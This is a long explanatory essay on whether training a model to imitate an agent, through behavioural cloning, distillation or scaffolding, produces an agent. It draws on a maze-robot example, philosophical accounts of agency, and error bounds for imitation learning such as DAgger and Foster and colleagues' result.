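# Does training a model to imitate an agent produce an agent?

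## What does it mean to train a model on an agent's outputs?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of how a person or another system acted. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces it back to ALVINN, a driving system from the late 1980s that turned camera images directly into steering commands. Engineers have since applied it to robots, video games, medical treatment decisions and text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on it heavily. They first learn by predicting what people wrote, and many then learn from records of other AI systems at work.

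Whoever produced those records was usually trying to achieve a goal. For example, a driver steers to stay on the road. But training grades the model only on whether its output matches the driver's. Whether a model can acquire agency this way depends on what the records contain and how the training process uses them.

### A robot in a maze, and its copy

In a simple example, a neural network steers a small wheeled robot through a maze. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. At each junction, it takes in the camera image and outputs a probability for each possible move: left, right, straight on or back. A rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation is called a policy. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations, actions and results from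 one run through the maze.

The robot learned its policy by reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards that follow from its own actions. Its engineers set a reward of one point for reaching the exit and a small penalty for every move. At the start the robot turned more or less at random. After each run, a training program adjusted the weights to make moves that had led to a high total more probable. The robot received only a score for the moves it tried, not the correct turns, so it had to try other moves to find out whether they were better. An early wrong turn also changed every junction that came after it, and the robot might lose points for it only many moves later.

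Now the engineers switch the training program off, send the finished robot through a thousand mazes and save everything. They take a fresh network with random weights (call it the copy) and train it by supervised learning, which means training a model to match the correct output supplied for each input. Here, each input is what the robot's camera showed at one junction, and the correct output is the move the robot made there. Supervised learning on pairs of situation and action is called behavioural cloning, and it is the simplest kind of imitation learning.

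Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the training objective from one question: how probable would the recorded moves be if the copy had been choosing? Treat the moves as independent, and the answer is a product, π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … over all of them. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which computers handle better and which peaks at the same weights. Training software by convention makes a number small instead of large, so the sign flips. What remains for each pair is the loss:

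loss = −ln π(a | s)

The loss is the negative log of the probability that the copy gives to the robot's action. If the robot turned left and the copy had given left a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The training program calculates which small change in the weights would lower the average loss over a batch of situation-action pairs, makes that change and moves to the next batch.

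The formula has no term for reward or for what happened after the move. The program shuffles the pairs, so the copy may get move 40 of one maze followed by move 3 of another, and Santana concedes that treating the pairs as independent ignores the connection between consecutive moves. The copy also doesn't drive anything while it trains. Suppose it favours a right turn where the robot went left, and the right turn leads to a dead end. The loss goes up, the weights change, and training continues with the next pair. The copy never enters the dead end or receives the result of any move of its own. It first receives such results when it controls the wheels, and small errors can then take it into corridors that the robot's records do not cover.

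Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this experiment with Atari games instead of mazes in *Policy Distillation* (2015). They trained a separate network by reward on each of ten games, froze it, recorded its outputs alongside the screen images, and trained new networks on the recordings. On the four games where they compared training methods, copies trained with the loss above to predict only the original's preferred move scored between 78% and 148% of the original's points. Test games started from positions that human players had reached, so memorising a sequence of moves would have helped little.

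Copies with a fifteenth of the parameters still played about as well as the originals. Rusu and colleagues suspect that the originals needed the extra parameters for learning, because they had to pass through a series of policies, and that the final policy needs far fewer. If so, a copy can reproduce the original's play without most of the capacity the original needed to learn it.

### Distillation and other variants

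Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish it from imitation, in which the student learns from the single action the expert took (a hard label, such as "left"). In distillation, as they use the term, the student learns from the teacher's confidence in each possible action (a soft label, such as "80% left, 20% right"). Writers on language models use the word more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to any training of a student on a more powerful model's outputs, and that broad sense is now the common one.

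What a student learns depends on the kind of label it is trained on. On every game in the four-game comparison, students trained to match the teacher's relative preferences among moves did best, and those trained to match its raw estimates of future reward did worst, scoring as low as 34% of the teacher's score on Breakout. The choice between two moves often depends on a tiny difference in those estimates, so a student can get nearly all of them right and still choose badly.

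Engineers can also change whether the student or the teacher produces the situations the student trains on, or which runs it learns from. In on-policy distillation, the student acts and the teacher supplies the target for each step the student reaches. The copy would drive through the maze itself, and the robot's network would supply the move to make at each junction. In filtered imitation, engineers discard the runs in which the robot never found the exit and train the copy on the rest. The copy still gets no score, but selecting runs by whether they succeeded introduces a reward.

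| Training process | Who makes the moves | What the learner receives | Where reward enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The learner | A score for its own moves | Directly |
| Behavioural cloning | The teacher | The teacher's move in each recorded situation | Nowhere in the copying |
| Distillation with soft labels | Usually the teacher | The teacher's probability for every move | Nowhere in the copying |
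| On-policy distillation | The learner | The teacher's target for each situation the learner reached | Nowhere in the copying |
| Filtered imitation | The teacher | The teacher's moves from successful runs only | Through the choice of runs |

### Agency, and four things a copy might inherit

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent, as *The AI Agent Index* (2025) acknowledges. Goal-directed behaviour is roughly the closest they come to agreement, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds it in all seven of the leading definitions it compares. From here on, agency means choosing outputs for their effects on later events, over many steps, in pursuit of some outcome. A music box is not an agent in this sense because, although it produces a long series of outputs that have effects, nothing selects the notes for those effects.

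This sense is close to the one in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), where an agent generates actions toward an objective and needs a model of how actions relate to outcomes. It also allows for degrees. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) puts a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, on the same scale as a chess engine that plans many moves ahead. This sense is more demanding than much everyday usage. *The AI Agent Index* counts a system as goal-directed if it acts as if it were pursuing an objective, and a good enough copy of an agent would automatically pass that test. Philosophers dispute whether passing it is enough.

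The dispute is easier to work on in parts, because the copy might inherit at least four things from the robot. The simplest is behaviour, which we can check by putting both in the same maze and seeing whether they make the same moves. The loss measures this directly for the recorded situations, and the Atari results show that imitation can work very well. Mazes unlike the recorded ones are a harder test.

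Planning means considering future actions and their results before choosing the present action. The robot's network may do something like this internally, tracing the corridors ahead before the robot turns. It may equally have learned a rule, such as keeping to the left-hand wall, that gets the robot out. The recorded move is "left" either way, so a network trained to copy a planner could have learned a simpler rule that produces the same moves. Blocking a corridor in plain view would help distinguish the two, because a planner would turn off early while a wall-follower would drive up to the block.

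Imitation may also fail to copy the ability to keep learning. The robot improved because a training program outside the network kept changing its weights, and recordings of the finished robot contain no trace of that program. Stanford CS 224R's lecture *Imitation Learning* lists the lack of a framework for learning from experience among the method's limits. But some networks also adapt during a run while their weights stay fixed, for instance by keeping track of dead ends they have already tried. That kind of learning does show up in a trajectory, so a copy could in principle pick it up.

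Goals are the hardest to infer from the records. Suppose a green lamp hung over the exit of every training maze. The robot was rewarded for reaching the exit, but a robot that steered for green lamps would have made the same moves and earned the same reward. A model trained to copy those moves could learn to steer for exits or for lamps. It could also have no goal and simply turn left wherever the view resembles one where the robot turned left. A separate method, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer the reward that would explain an expert's behaviour, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis mention ambiguity in that behaviour as a problem its developers had to address.

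The four answers can differ. A copy could match the robot move for move in familiar mazes without planning. It could plan competently but head for the lamp where the robot headed for the exit. Or it could share the robot's planning and goal but repeat one mistake forever because it cannot learn. Agency in the working sense requires something like planning and something like a goal. It does not require further learning, though an agent that cannot learn is much more limited. Evidence about behaviour is the easiest to collect, but we can infer little from it alone about planning, goals or learning.

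### Three routes in use

Most of the argument concerns language models, and there developers get from the records of agents to possible new agents by three routes.

The most basic case is predicting human text. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The loss has the same form as the maze loss. It is the negative log-probability of the token the writer used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The people who wrote the text were agents trying to win an argument, get a refund or fix a program, and Stanford CS 224R counts text messages among the demonstrations that people already produce in daily life. Their text is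 a less complete record than the robot's, though. In one example from the lecture, two people answer "how are you?" and go on to different subjects, a basketball game and a lunch date, because each knows something that isn't in the text so far.

Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, or train it further, on the trajectories of a stronger AI agent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form. The teacher works through tasks with tools such as a command line, and the student is then trained to minimize the negative log-probability of each of the teacher's decisions, given everything that happened before it. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses 30,395 such demonstrations and computes the loss only on the assistant's text. The tools' outputs stay in the input, but the student isn't trained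 to predict them. So unlike the copy in the maze, this student does see the results of earlier actions when it predicts the next one, but those actions were all the teacher's.

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) trained two students, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on command-line trajectories from four teacher models, including Claude Opus 4.6. It focused on tasks that all four teachers had solved, which makes this filtered imitation. At every turn, the teachers wrote an analysis and a plan as well as the commands. Part of their planning is therefore in the output, whereas any planning the robot did was hidden inside its network. A student can learn to reproduce the written planning, but it can also learn to produce text that looks like a plan and doesn't guide its actions.

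The remaining route needs no further training. A developer places a predictor in a scaffold, the program around a model that supplies a loop, tools, memory and instructions. Many researchers call this a harness, and *SIA* (2026) uses both words for every fixed part of the agent outside the model's weights. Claude Code and Codex CLI, two of the scaffolds in *PostTrainBench* (2026), manage the loop in which the model chooses a tool, the program runs it and the model chooses again.

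A short program would be enough to let a base model steer the robot in the maze. The program describes the junction in words, has the model continue the text, picks out the first direction it finds, turns the wheels, adds a description of the next junction and repeats. The model's weights don't change. If the robot reaches the exit, it is not obvious whether the credit belongs to the model or to the program. Luo and colleagues avoid this choice by treating the model, its stored resources (such as memories and skills) and the harness together as the agent. They cite earlier studies in which behaviour changed substantially when the harness changed but the model did not.

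Developers combine these routes. The Qwen student models began as text predictors, were then trained on trajectories, and were tested inside a fixed scaffold, Terminus-2. Developers of general-purpose models commonly add reinforcement learning, so the skill of a commercial coding agent is weak evidence of what imitation alone can do. Experiments in which the learner received no reward are better evidence.

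## Is a perfect copy of an agent itself an agent?

Suppose that in every maze anyone could build, the copy gives each move the same probability as the robot's network does. Real clones fall short of this, but the assumption removes any doubt about the copy's skill. Some philosophers would still deny that the copy is an agent, because it learned its moves in the wrong way. Others think agency depends only on what a system would do now, so the copy is an agent if and only if the robot is.

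### Butlin's argument from history

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that the copy is not an agent. He starts from the idea that agents pursue goals, which set a standard by which their acts can succeed or fail. A glacier has no goal in this sense, because it cannot carve a valley wrongly. A heart can pump badly, because pumping is its function, but it is not an agent either. So he needs to explain which histories give a system goals and which give it only functions.

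He builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought. For Dretske, an output is an action if three conditions hold:

1. Some type of internal state in the system correlates with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state, because the state occurs when there are pellets to eat and they taste good. Dretske would say that the bird now pecks because it believes there are pellets in front of it.

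The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could set up the same link, so it is unclear why learning should be necessary. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that a full defence would need more than this but accepts Dretske's claim that learning is necessary, so his own argument depends on a premise he has only partly defended.

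Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained by supervised learning to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas and triggers the output "panda", and training preserved the link between the pattern and the output because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything.

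What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is a training process that responds to where its outputs lead. Its feedback is the correct label for the current picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. He contrasts it with DQN, a network that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves that estimate in the direction of this error:

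R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it just received, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

The same rule would work in a maze. Suppose turning left at junction A leads to junction B, and going straight on at B leads to the exit and earns one point. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, each update closes half the error, and moves carry no penalty. On the first run, the left turn at A earns nothing and its error is zero, while going straight on at B earns the point, so its error is 1 and its estimate rises to 0.5. On the second run, the left turn still earns nothing, but its error is now 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate rises too. The robot comes to favour the left turn because it leads to the junction where the robot can earn the point.

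Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and makes it the core of his "instrumental view". An entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as the result of a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and its function is to bring about a certain kind of feedback (such as reward) over whole episodes.

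An agent has to learn its useful behaviour from the consequences of its actions. If programmers write the best route through a maze into a robot, its moves are useful but it never learned them. Those moves don't make the robot an agent, even if it also learns something else.

By this definition, a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent, even though it learns from reward, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. A planner that uses a map supplied by its programmers is not an agent either, however far ahead it searches, because it has learned nothing. A reinforcement learner is still an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because the right kind of learning still explains its outputs.

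Base models are not agents on this view. In training, the next word always comes from the recorded text, whatever the model predicted, so the model cannot learn to exploit the effects of its own words. When people use the model to write, its words do become part of its input, but it was not trained to make use of that. (Butlin's later criterion, as summarised in Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, concerns what a system is capable of, and some language models in scaffolds meet it.) *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a predictor has no apparent incentive to take steps whose benefits extend beyond a single prediction.

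The supervised clone of a reinforcement learner is a harder case. In one sense, it acts for the sake of consequences, because it learned its moves from a teacher that chose them for their consequences. Butlin replies that the consequences explain only where the training data came from. The cloning program itself does not use them, and would run in exactly the same way on the records of a robot that wandered at random. Butlin therefore concludes that the clone is not an agent. On this view, the best of Rusu and colleagues' Atari copies was not an agent, even though it outscored its teacher, which was one.

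### How much can history decide?

Any view that agency requires a history of learning has to deal with swampman, a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes it, a quantum fluke produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person, with no ancestors and no past. On such a view, swampman is not an agent when it first gets up and walks home. Butlin accepts this conclusion, but many people would rather give up the theory.

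Butlin has a reason for not relying on present reasoning instead. Neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before it produces an output, so an account based on what happens in the moment seems unable to distinguish them. But DQN's outputs affect its next inputs, while AlexNet's do not. Butlin answers that connecting AlexNet's outputs to its inputs would not make it an agent, because its training method would still ignore sequences. That seems right about AlexNet, which never learned to steer anything, but it is less convincing about the clone, which steers as well as the robot.

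Other philosophers who rely on history are more generous to systems trained by prediction. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that reducing the loss is a kind of artificial selection, and can give a network's weights functions much as natural selection gives them to organs. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) favours an approach by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. A frog snaps at small black flying things, and the habit lasted because those things tended to be food. By that standard, the clone can succeed or fail at agreeing with the robot, because such agreement shaped its weights. Butlin could accept all of this, since he allows that supervised learning produces functions and denies only that it produces goals.

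Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) take a middle position, in which an agent's "accessible history", its environment and the range of ways it can adapt all influence its actions and goals. If only accessible history counts, it is hard to see how two systems with the same contents could differ.

### Accounts based on what a system would do now

Dennett's own approach does not depend on a system's origins. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as if it had beliefs and goals, and see whether that helps to predict what it does. This helps with a chess program, whose next moves we can predict by assuming that it wants to capture the queen, but adds nothing with a pocket calculator. Assuming that the robot is heading for the exit predicts its behaviour and a perfect copy's equally well, so on this approach either both are agents or neither is.

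A standard based only on actual behaviour can count something as an agent by accident. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to motivate a stricter test, defining agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

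Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. The experimenters then change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and let the mouse discover this over repeated trials. The two chances swap, so a mouse that is after cheese will start going left.

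The method can also distinguish what the mouse wants from its means of getting it. If the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse stands, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that identifies decisions and goals from data. They prove that it gives the correct result under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the changes.

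A thermostat on its own fails this test, because if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces, because the policy will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Butlin reaches the opposite conclusion about the frozen policy.

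The clone fails for the same reason. Suppose an engineer swaps the wheel controls, so that the command "left" turns the robot right. The frozen robot and the frozen clone both keep giving the old commands. If the engineer restarts the robot's reinforcement learning, its commands change, because the old ones no longer lead to the exit. But restarting the cloning program on the old records changes nothing, because the clone still matches them perfectly. The clone would adapt only if the robot first retrained with the swapped controls and someone recorded it again.

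Cloning does respond to changes in the records. If the engineer edits them so that every "left" becomes "right", a retrained clone will follow the edited records. By the same test, the clone together with its training program is an agent of a sort, and its aim is to agree with the records. Reaching the exit is an aim of the system only if the system also includes the robot's own training.

The answer depends on where one draws the boundary around the system, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their classifications depend on which variables a modeller includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* and argue that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. Once someone has specified the system and the change, though, whether the system would adapt is a matter of fact.

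The verdict on frozen policies holds only "generally", and a frozen language model may be an exception. People count as agents under this test because they adjust when someone tells them that their actions now have different effects. If a frozen language model read in its prompt that the wheel controls were swapped, it might give the opposite command. It would then seem to pass in the same way, with no change to its weights.

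Machine learning researchers routinely call anything they train by reinforcement learning an "agent". This habit is older than modern neural networks and isn't based on any discovery about what happens inside them. "Policy" is a better word for the trained network because it leaves open whether the network plans or pursues anything. Butlin argues that his view has the merit of justifying the usual terminology, but a naming convention is weak support for a theory of agency.

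In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) combines the two present-day accounts. On this account, an AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour across environments to achieve coherent goals. Ward regards these criteria as essentially equivalent. For the frozen clone, whether they are equivalent depends on what "adapts" means. A clone that finds the exit of an unfamiliar maze has adapted its behaviour to the maze, but its policy has not changed.

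### Degrees of agency

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids a single yes or no by scoring systems on five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, in roughly Dennett's sense;
- autonomy, or acting without someone else's prompting and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge;
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
- planning;
- intentionality, or acting for reasons.

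If one system scores higher on planning and another on efficacy, there may be no fact about which is more of an agent overall. But a system without any goal-directedness is not an agent at all. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, also assumes that agency takes a range of forms, and counts ordinary reinforcement learners as minimal agents.

The perfect copy exposes a tension in Dung's account. Dung considers it a virtue that the account allows agency to come from evolution, design or anything else. But Dung also agrees with Butlin that sensitivity to instrumental value counts towards planning only if the system learned it. The copy did learn, but from a process in which instrumental value played no part. Dung justifies the requirement by saying that planning needs a minimum of flexibility, and a system either has that flexibility now or lacks it, however it was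 trained. On that reasoning, the copy should get the same score as the robot.

### The same cases, compared

The table gives each account's verdict on five cases. Several entries apply a test to a case its proponents did not discuss.

| Case | Butlin | Intentional stance | Kenton and colleagues, finished system alone | Kenton and colleagues, with the process that made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of maze moves, written by a programmer | No | Yes, in mazes the table covers | No | Yes, if the programmer would have changed it |
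| AlexNet | No | Barely | No | Yes, aiming at correct labels |
| Frozen game-playing reinforcement learner | Yes | Yes | Generally not | Yes, aiming at reward |
| Its supervised clone | No | Yes | Generally not | Yes, aiming at agreement with the teacher |
| Two identical weight files, one from each kind of training | Only the reinforcement learner's | Both | Generally neither | Both, with different aims |

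Dretske's original conditions exclude the programmer's table and admit everything else, including AlexNet. Dung would side with the intentional stance on goal-directedness. Dung says that attributing goals to a calculator adds nothing, but that the goal of accurate text prediction is the best guide to a large base model's behavior. The line between such cases isn't always clear, and AlexNet could fall on either side.

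The clearest test is the case where the two files are identical. Two large networks trained separately would almost never end up with the same billions of numbers, but a small example is easy to build. An engineer could make two copies of a table that lists a preferred move for each junction of a maze, filling in one by reinforcement learning and the other from the robot's recorded moves. If both methods work perfectly, the saved files are identical byte for byte, and an engineer who mixed them up could not tell them apart by any test. On Butlin's view, only the copy trained by reinforcement learning produces actions.

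Ordinary file copying makes this view hard to maintain. Engineers duplicate weight files constantly, and the network that runs in a product is usually a duplicate of the one that was trained. Butlin says his claims are about particular implementations, not abstract algorithms, so he needs to say whether a duplicate inherits the original's history. If it doesn't, almost no deployed system is an agent. If it does, presumably that is because copying preserved what the original had learned, but perfect cloning preserved that too. He could reply that duplication copies the mechanism, whereas cloning builds a new one that gives the same outputs. That is a good reply when the mechanisms differ, but here they are identical.

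### What depends on the verdict

Two identical files of weights give the same output in every situation, including untested ones, even if their histories differ. History is still useful evidence when the weights are too complicated to understand, because how a network learned can suggest where it might fail. But if two files are known to be identical, anything we learn from one file's history applies equally to the other.

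Behaviour can diverge if training resumes, because a reinforcement learning program would push its file towards higher reward, while a cloning program would push its file towards matching the records. This difference comes from the programs, because if the engineer swapped the files first, each would develop as the other would have.

History matters more to what counts as a mistake. If both files produce the same wrong turn into a dead end, the robot has failed to do what its training rewarded, but the clone has succeeded, because it was trained to make the turns the robot would make. Both files might also steer for the green lamp in a maze where the lamp no longer hangs over the exit. On a historical account, the robot is still pursuing the exit, but badly. On a present-day account, it is pursuing lamps, which is the more useful description for predicting where it will go next.

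Whether a perfect copy counts as an agent might also matter morally. Dung asks whether agency contributes to moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake. If it does, and agency depends on history, then deleting one of two identical files could be worse than deleting the other. Ward raises the related question of whether, if an AI system were a person, every copy of its weights would be a separate individual or the same one. Dung also asks when AI systems might seek power, but the origin of the files makes no difference to that question if their contents are the same.

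Agency in the working sense depends on how a system chooses its outputs now. If the robot is an agent, an exact copy of its weights is also an agent when it runs in the same robot. A copy that matches only the robot's behaviour is less certain to be an agent, since an enormous lookup table could in principle produce all the same moves without considering their consequences.

Butlin also writes that a language model cannot produce one output for the sake of later ones unless its outputs affected its inputs during training. No experiment could refute this if it is part of the definition of agency, but if it is a claim about what networks can learn to compute, it could be false, because a network might learn to look ahead just by imitating a teacher that does.

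## When does copying an agent's actions reproduce its behaviour?

In practice, a copy learns from a limited set of records, so it will sometimes make a move that the robot would not. How much harm this does depends on whether the copy can recover. Even a copy that predicts the robot's moves as well as the records allow can fail if the robot relied on information that the records omit, or if the records mix skilled players with poor ones. More records of the same kind reduce ordinary mistakes but solve neither of these problems.

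### How small errors grow

Suppose a maze takes 100 moves, and the copy chooses wrongly 1% of the time at junctions the robot visits. If its mistakes are independent, it makes 100 correct moves in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so most runs contain a mistake. After a mistake, the copy may enter a corridor that the robot never entered. It has no examples to follow there, so it may keep making wrong moves until the run ends.

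Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let e be the copy's average error rate in the situations the expert visits, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The bound then follows from a short argument:

1. Until its first mistake, the copy has made the same moves as the expert, so it is still in situations the expert visits. Its chance of making its first mistake at a given step is no higher than its error rate at that step.
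2. Added up over T steps, the chance of making any mistake at all is at most eT.
3. A run that contains a mistake costs at most T more than the expert's run.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most eT × T = eT². With e = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 100, so the copy could waste the whole run.

If mistakes are independent, the loss is smaller but still grows quickly with the length of the maze. A copy that wastes every move from its first mistake onwards wastes, on average, about 37 moves in a 100-move maze and about half a move in a ten-move maze. Making the maze ten times longer therefore makes the loss about 70 times larger.

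An example from a Harvard lecture comes very close to the full bound. In the maze version, the copy always turns the wrong way at the first junction but would turn the right way at the other 99, so its average error rate on the robot's route is 1%. If the robot earns a point for every move after the first, the copy loses all 99 points because it never reaches the other junctions.

Text has the same problem, because a predictor trained on correct text has to continue from its own output when it writes. In one simple case of this kind, which Ross and Bagnell credit to Kääriäinen in later work with Gordon, a 1% error rate in training leads to about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100 predictions.

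### Letting the expert correct the learner

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert acts first, and a training program fits a copy to the records. Then the copy acts, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the copy reaches. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new copy on all of them, and repeats. On-policy distillation of language models uses the same principle.

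Suppose the copy disagrees with the expert at rate e in the situations the copy itself reaches. Compare a run in which the copy makes the first 40 moves and the expert makes the rest with a run in which the expert takes over after 39. The runs differ only in who makes move 40. If one wrong move adds at most u to the total penalty when the expert makes every later move, then letting the copy make move 40 adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree on that move. Changing a run of T moves from all expert to all copy takes T such steps, so it adds at most ueT to the total penalty.

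If a wrong turn adds one move, u is 1, and the bound for the 100-move maze is eT = 1 instead of 100. If the expert needs five moves to recover, the bound is 5. But if a wrong turn drops the robot down a shaft, u is about 100, and the expert's advice has not improved the bound. The first error rate is also measured where the expert goes and the second where the copy goes, and 99% accuracy may be harder for the copy to reach in unusual parts of the maze.

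Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A controller cloned from a human's laps kept falling off, and adding more laps did not help, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned controller often got stuck against an obstacle, a situation missing from the expert's examples. DAgger's controllers eventually learned to get free, and the best covered about 3,000 units on average in stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

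The drawback is that a person has to keep answering questions. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta et al., 2025) replaced the human with a search program for robot manipulation. The system learns to predict an action's outcome and to score how closely that outcome resembles the expert's runs. It uses both to test corrections before it moves. It also trains the original policy on the corrected actions, which amounts to DAgger with the search as the expert. On 12 tasks, it consistently did better than policies cloned from the same demonstrations, and a gap remained even when the cloned policies had five to ten times as many demonstrations.

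### Why longer tasks need not be harder to copy

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the main theoretical reason to think that cloning from fixed records is inferior to asking the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the case is weaker than it looked. They studied cloning with the negative-log-probability loss, which is the one most people use anyway. For an expert that always makes the same move in the same situation, they proved that

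expected loss of reward ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward available in a run, n is the number of recorded runs, N is the number of policies the learner could choose among, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For networks with continuous weights, another measure of complexity replaces N. With a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 140R/n, so 14,000 recorded runs would limit the loss to 1% of R. This holds whether each run has 100 moves or 10,000, because T does not appear in the bound.

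This does not contradict the eT² bound, which takes e as given. Every record of the maze includes the first junction, so a copy trained on thousands of records has thousands of examples of the right turn there. A sensible training method would not produce a copy that always takes the wrong one.

The proof considers the chance that the expert and the copy disagree at least once during a whole run, rather than at each step. This chance is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. An error rate measured on the expert's runs therefore also applies to the copy's runs without being multiplied by T, and disagreement can make a run worse by at most R.

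The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner's network can represent the expert's policy.
- The learner uses the same weights at every step. If it had a separate policy for each step, ln N would grow with T.
- The total reward does not grow with the length of the run. If each step can earn a point, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger when mistakes are easy to undo.
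- The training program actually finds the policy with the lowest loss.

If the expert sometimes randomises, the upper bound on the loss generally shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records, instead of the twice as many needed when the expert never randomises.

Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that asking the expert questions cannot give a better guarantee for all tasks, because on some very simple tasks every method does about equally badly, with or without access to an expert. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, the copy's loss stayed flat or fell slightly as the runs got longer, with total reward scaled to the same range at every length. Their experiments with generated text gave a similar but less clear result.

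I still think compounding error is a real problem, since the racing controller did fall off the track. But that controller was a linear function of the image, and there is no reason to think it could represent everything the human driver did. A task's length alone does not rule out cloning, so an argument that imitators must fail at long tasks needs to identify which condition for successful cloning is not met.

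### When the expert knew something the copy does not

Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the copy sees everything the expert used to choose its moves. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a game with two boxes to show what can happen when it doesn't. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Every record therefore shows a prize, half of them in box 1 and half in box 2.

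A predictor trained on these records works perfectly while the expert plays. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, and Bayes' rule gives the right answer:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

When the predictor itself plays, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and the choice becomes part of the history it uses for its next prediction. An expert made the choice in every record the predictor trained on, so it does the same calculation and predicts a prize with probability 1, although the true probability is ½. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

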